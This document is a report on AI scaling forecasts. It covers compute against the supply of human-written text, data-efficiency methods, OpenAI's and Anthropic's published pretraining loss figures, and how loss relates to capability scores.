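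Mixture-of-experts models can train on the same text with far less computation than dense models that follow the rule of twenty tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro processed 33 trillion tokens in about 10²⁵ operations, because it was trained on 673 tokens per active parameter. At twenty tokens per parameter, training on the same text would have taken 34 times as much computation. The rule of twenty comes from dense models, so it is unclear how far a developer could usefully lower the ratio for a mixture-of-experts model.

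Outsiders can only guess the ratio for closed models. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov revised his guess about Anthropic's Opus 4 models after McCandlish's statement, from 650 billion active parameters at 120 tokens each to 450 billion at 60. That cuts the estimated training text from 78 trillion tokens to 27 trillion and, by the 6ND formula, the computation from 3 × 10²⁶ operations to about 7 × 10²⁵. Such guesses are a weak basis for a forecast, since one sentence from the company changed the estimated amount of text by a factor of three.

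### How long the text will last

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public text written by people. On current trends, they expect developers to train on datasets about as large as that stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers overtrain their models. A 2024 revision of the paper puts the stock at about 300 trillion tokens after adjusting for quality and repetition, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

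At twenty tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens of text would support a training run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. If the computation used in the largest run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4 in mid-2025, it would reach that level in early 2028. The date would be the summer of 2026 with the lowest estimate of the stock of text, and mid-2029 with the highest. A tenfold error in the stock moves the date by only about three years, because computation grows much faster than text.

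Projections to 2030 therefore depend on what happens after developers run out of text. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumed in its median scenario that the largest training run would grow 4.6-fold a year until 2030. Under the rule of twenty, the largest run at the start of 2030 would need roughly 1,300 trillion tokens, more than the highest estimate of the stock of text. The paper also projected around 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027. If Anthropic can advance the frontier below that level, fewer developers may need to cross it.

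Villalobos and colleagues suggest that once human text runs short, progress could continue through model-generated text, transfer from other kinds of data, and methods that let models learn more from each token.

### When parameters replace text

Even under the Chinchilla law, a developer with only 30 trillion tokens can lower the loss by using more than 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations to train a larger model, which shrinks the size term and leaves the data term unchanged. The table applies the refitted law to a single pass over 30 trillion tokens. Its last column gives the computation that would reach the same loss if text were unlimited.

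| Operations | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Loss above the ideal (nats) | Operations with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 trillion | 20 | 0.053 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 15 trillion | 2 | 0.037 | 1.9 × 10²⁷ |
| 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 150 trillion | 0.2 | 0.030 | 6.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 2.7 × 10²⁹ | 1,500 trillion | 0.02 | 0.027 | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |

When text is limited, the first tenfold increase in computation is worth as much as a sevenfold increase with unlimited text. The second is worth about threefold and the third less than twofold. A text shortage would therefore slow progress gradually, over several years of growth in computation, and a forecast that assumes progress stops when text runs out is too pessimistic. The last two rows of the table are probably too optimistic, because the law assumes that extra parameters never do harm, and Muennighoff and colleagues found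 that they can.

Better training methods could delay the limit further. If a method makes each token worth k ordinary tokens, the text supports k² times as much computation, which delays the limit by 2 ln k / ln 5 years if computation grows fivefold a year. The data efficiency of 2.09 that Kim and colleagues measured for heavier weight decay would add about eleven months. Their extrapolated 5.17 for ensembles would add two years, and the best q0 result of about 13 would add a little over three. These delays would move a date of early 2028 to early 2029, 2030 or 2031, respectively. The supply of text, growing at 3% a year, would take 56 years to grow 5.17-fold.

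These dates depend on gains measured on 100 or 200 million tokens carrying over to a corpus at least 150,000 times larger. Each gain also counts only once, so a developer who has already adopted a method needs a new one for the next extension. Vegesna and colleagues extrapolate to models of more than a quadrillion parameters, which would require the gains to keep growing with computation, and nobody has tested that at such a scale.

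### Better text and better recipes

Data efficiency is only one way developers get more from a given amount of computation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the contributions of better text and better model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public corpus and one published open recipe (architecture, optimiser and training settings). They then trained combinations of these recipes and corpora with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Loss on a fixed test set would have favoured whichever corpus resembled it, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

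At the largest budget, models trained on the newest corpora needed 12.0 times less computation to reach a given score than models trained on the oldest, and the newest recipes needed 3.7 times less than the oldest. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying them gives a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year.

The gain from data came more from quality than quantity. At twenty tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ operations trains a model of about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens, so even the 2019 corpus, with 9 billion, was large enough. Later corpora are filtered more cleverly from much larger web scrapes. One uses a classifier trained to pick out text that improves a model's performance.

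Better filtering does not necessarily delay the text limit, because it discards text. If better text lets a developer shrink the model and the corpus in the same proportion, a 12-fold saving in computation means about 3.5 times fewer tokens. But if the filter keeps only a tenth of the raw text, what remains is as useful for training as about 35% of the original. Such a filter would hurt a developer who is short of text, though it would help one who is short of computation.

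Patel and Han also doubt that the factor of 12 applies to large models. A small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn the useful parts. This fits the biography experiments, in which junk text crowded out useful facts. Patel and Han say heavy filtering would also force the developer of a large model to repeat the remaining text dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger, less selective corpus. They also think the factor of 3.7 understates the value of work on models, because much of that work made very large runs possible.

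Magic, which develops coding agents, reports a much larger gain. In its own tests, its September 2026 recipe matched the base model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about 50 times fewer operations. Magic compared the models by their loss in bits per byte of text, which removes differences between tokenizers. Both scored 0.202 on private code that Magic had written or bought. The saving over DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 45-fold on recent research papers overall, 21-fold on mathematics papers and 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The model Kimi K3 wrote those solutions, which probably helps any model trained on similar machine-written text.

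DeepSeek's choice of ratio explains little of the gap. If the best ratio for its mixture were as low as 20 tokens per active parameter, training at 673 would waste about two thirds of the computation, leaving a factor of more than 15 to explain. If the best ratio were nearer the 248 used for A.X K2, almost the whole factor of 50 would remain. Magic attributes the gap to tens of changes to the architecture, optimiser, training objective and choice of text, and warns that many changes that help tiny models don't help large ones. It also cites signs that Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark are only 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2, so a 50-fold gain is far from typical.

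If Magic's result holds up, it matters more for the limit on available text than any of the data-efficiency methods do. Reaching the same loss with 50 times less computation would take about seven times fewer tokens if the ratio of tokens to parameters stayed the same. But Magic's charts plot only the product 6ND, so they don't show whether the saving came from a smaller model, less text or both.

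### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 pose the same problem. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of Pachocki's post, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 nats on OpenAI's held-out code and GPT-4 about 0.91. Loss changed little over the next three years, reaching 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and 0.732 with an unreleased model from the same month.

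Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured this acceleration at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Since February 2026, the loss has fallen about seven times faster than before. Growth in computation alone would not normally cause this. With the refitted exponents, a fivefold increase in computation each year cuts the loss above the ideal by about a quarter, so the yearly improvement should shrink. Something must have made the computation more effective, or OpenAI must have increased it much faster than the usual trend.

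Larger models are one possible cause of the lower loss, but OpenAI gave no parameter counts, token counts or training computation with the figures. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart plotted against training computation. Even that chart would not separate the effect of parameter count (N) from that of token count (D). Better text, a better optimiser or a larger share of code in the training mix could also have lowered the loss without any change in tokens per parameter.

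The size of the improvement is also hard to interpret without knowing the ideal loss for this code. Using the exponents for web text, going from 0.904 nats (GPT-4o) to 0.761 is equivalent to about 12 times as much computation if the ideal loss is 0.5 nats, and nearly 900 times as much if it is 0.7.

The measurements may also be unreliable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Anthropic's results make an artefact less likely. On Anthropic's test, which has a different scale, the loss stayed at 0.279 for three generations of Claude Sonnet between June 2024 and February 2025. It then fell to 0.250 by April 2026,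 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. The two companies used different test text and both saw large improvements in 2026, so the progress is probably real. But Anthropic's figures also come without model sizes or token counts.

### Why lower loss does not translate simply into skill

Forecasters care about what models can do, and loss is an uncertain guide to that. Kaplan compared loss with capability using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table gives the figures that 机器之心 reports. The losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

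| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 scored 15 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on whether it completes tasks, and from letting the model reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 predicted code better than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

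Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how fast open-weight reasoning models improve when the loss of their base models is held fixed. He measured the base-model loss of 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula that predicts the capability score from that loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% (uncertainty range 35% to 75%) of the rate at which the best open models improved overall. So around half of the progress would have continued if pretraining had not improved. The sample is small, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

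Loss also depends on details of training that have little to do with skill. Ivanov notes that a model that never writes the letter Z could be very capable, yet its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z. Kaplan argues that a different learning-rate schedule at the end of pretraining or an added training objective can also raise the loss without weakening the finished model. He raises this as an objection to using loss as a safety limit, but it also complicates forecasts, because several data-efficient recipes change the schedule or the objective.

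The points gained for a given drop in loss also vary. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's strongest internal model of November 2026, the loss fell by 0.012, six times as much, but the score rose by only 6.9 points. OpenAI's capability score also has not accelerated nearly as much as its loss, according to 机器之心's account of the METR analysis.

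Even so, some important abilities may appear only once the loss is low enough. Pachocki connects OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics with a model at about 0.76 nats and expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. At the rate METR measured, the internal model's successors would reach 0.70 in early 2027. But that date is uncertain because it extrapolates from less than a year of data, and thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.
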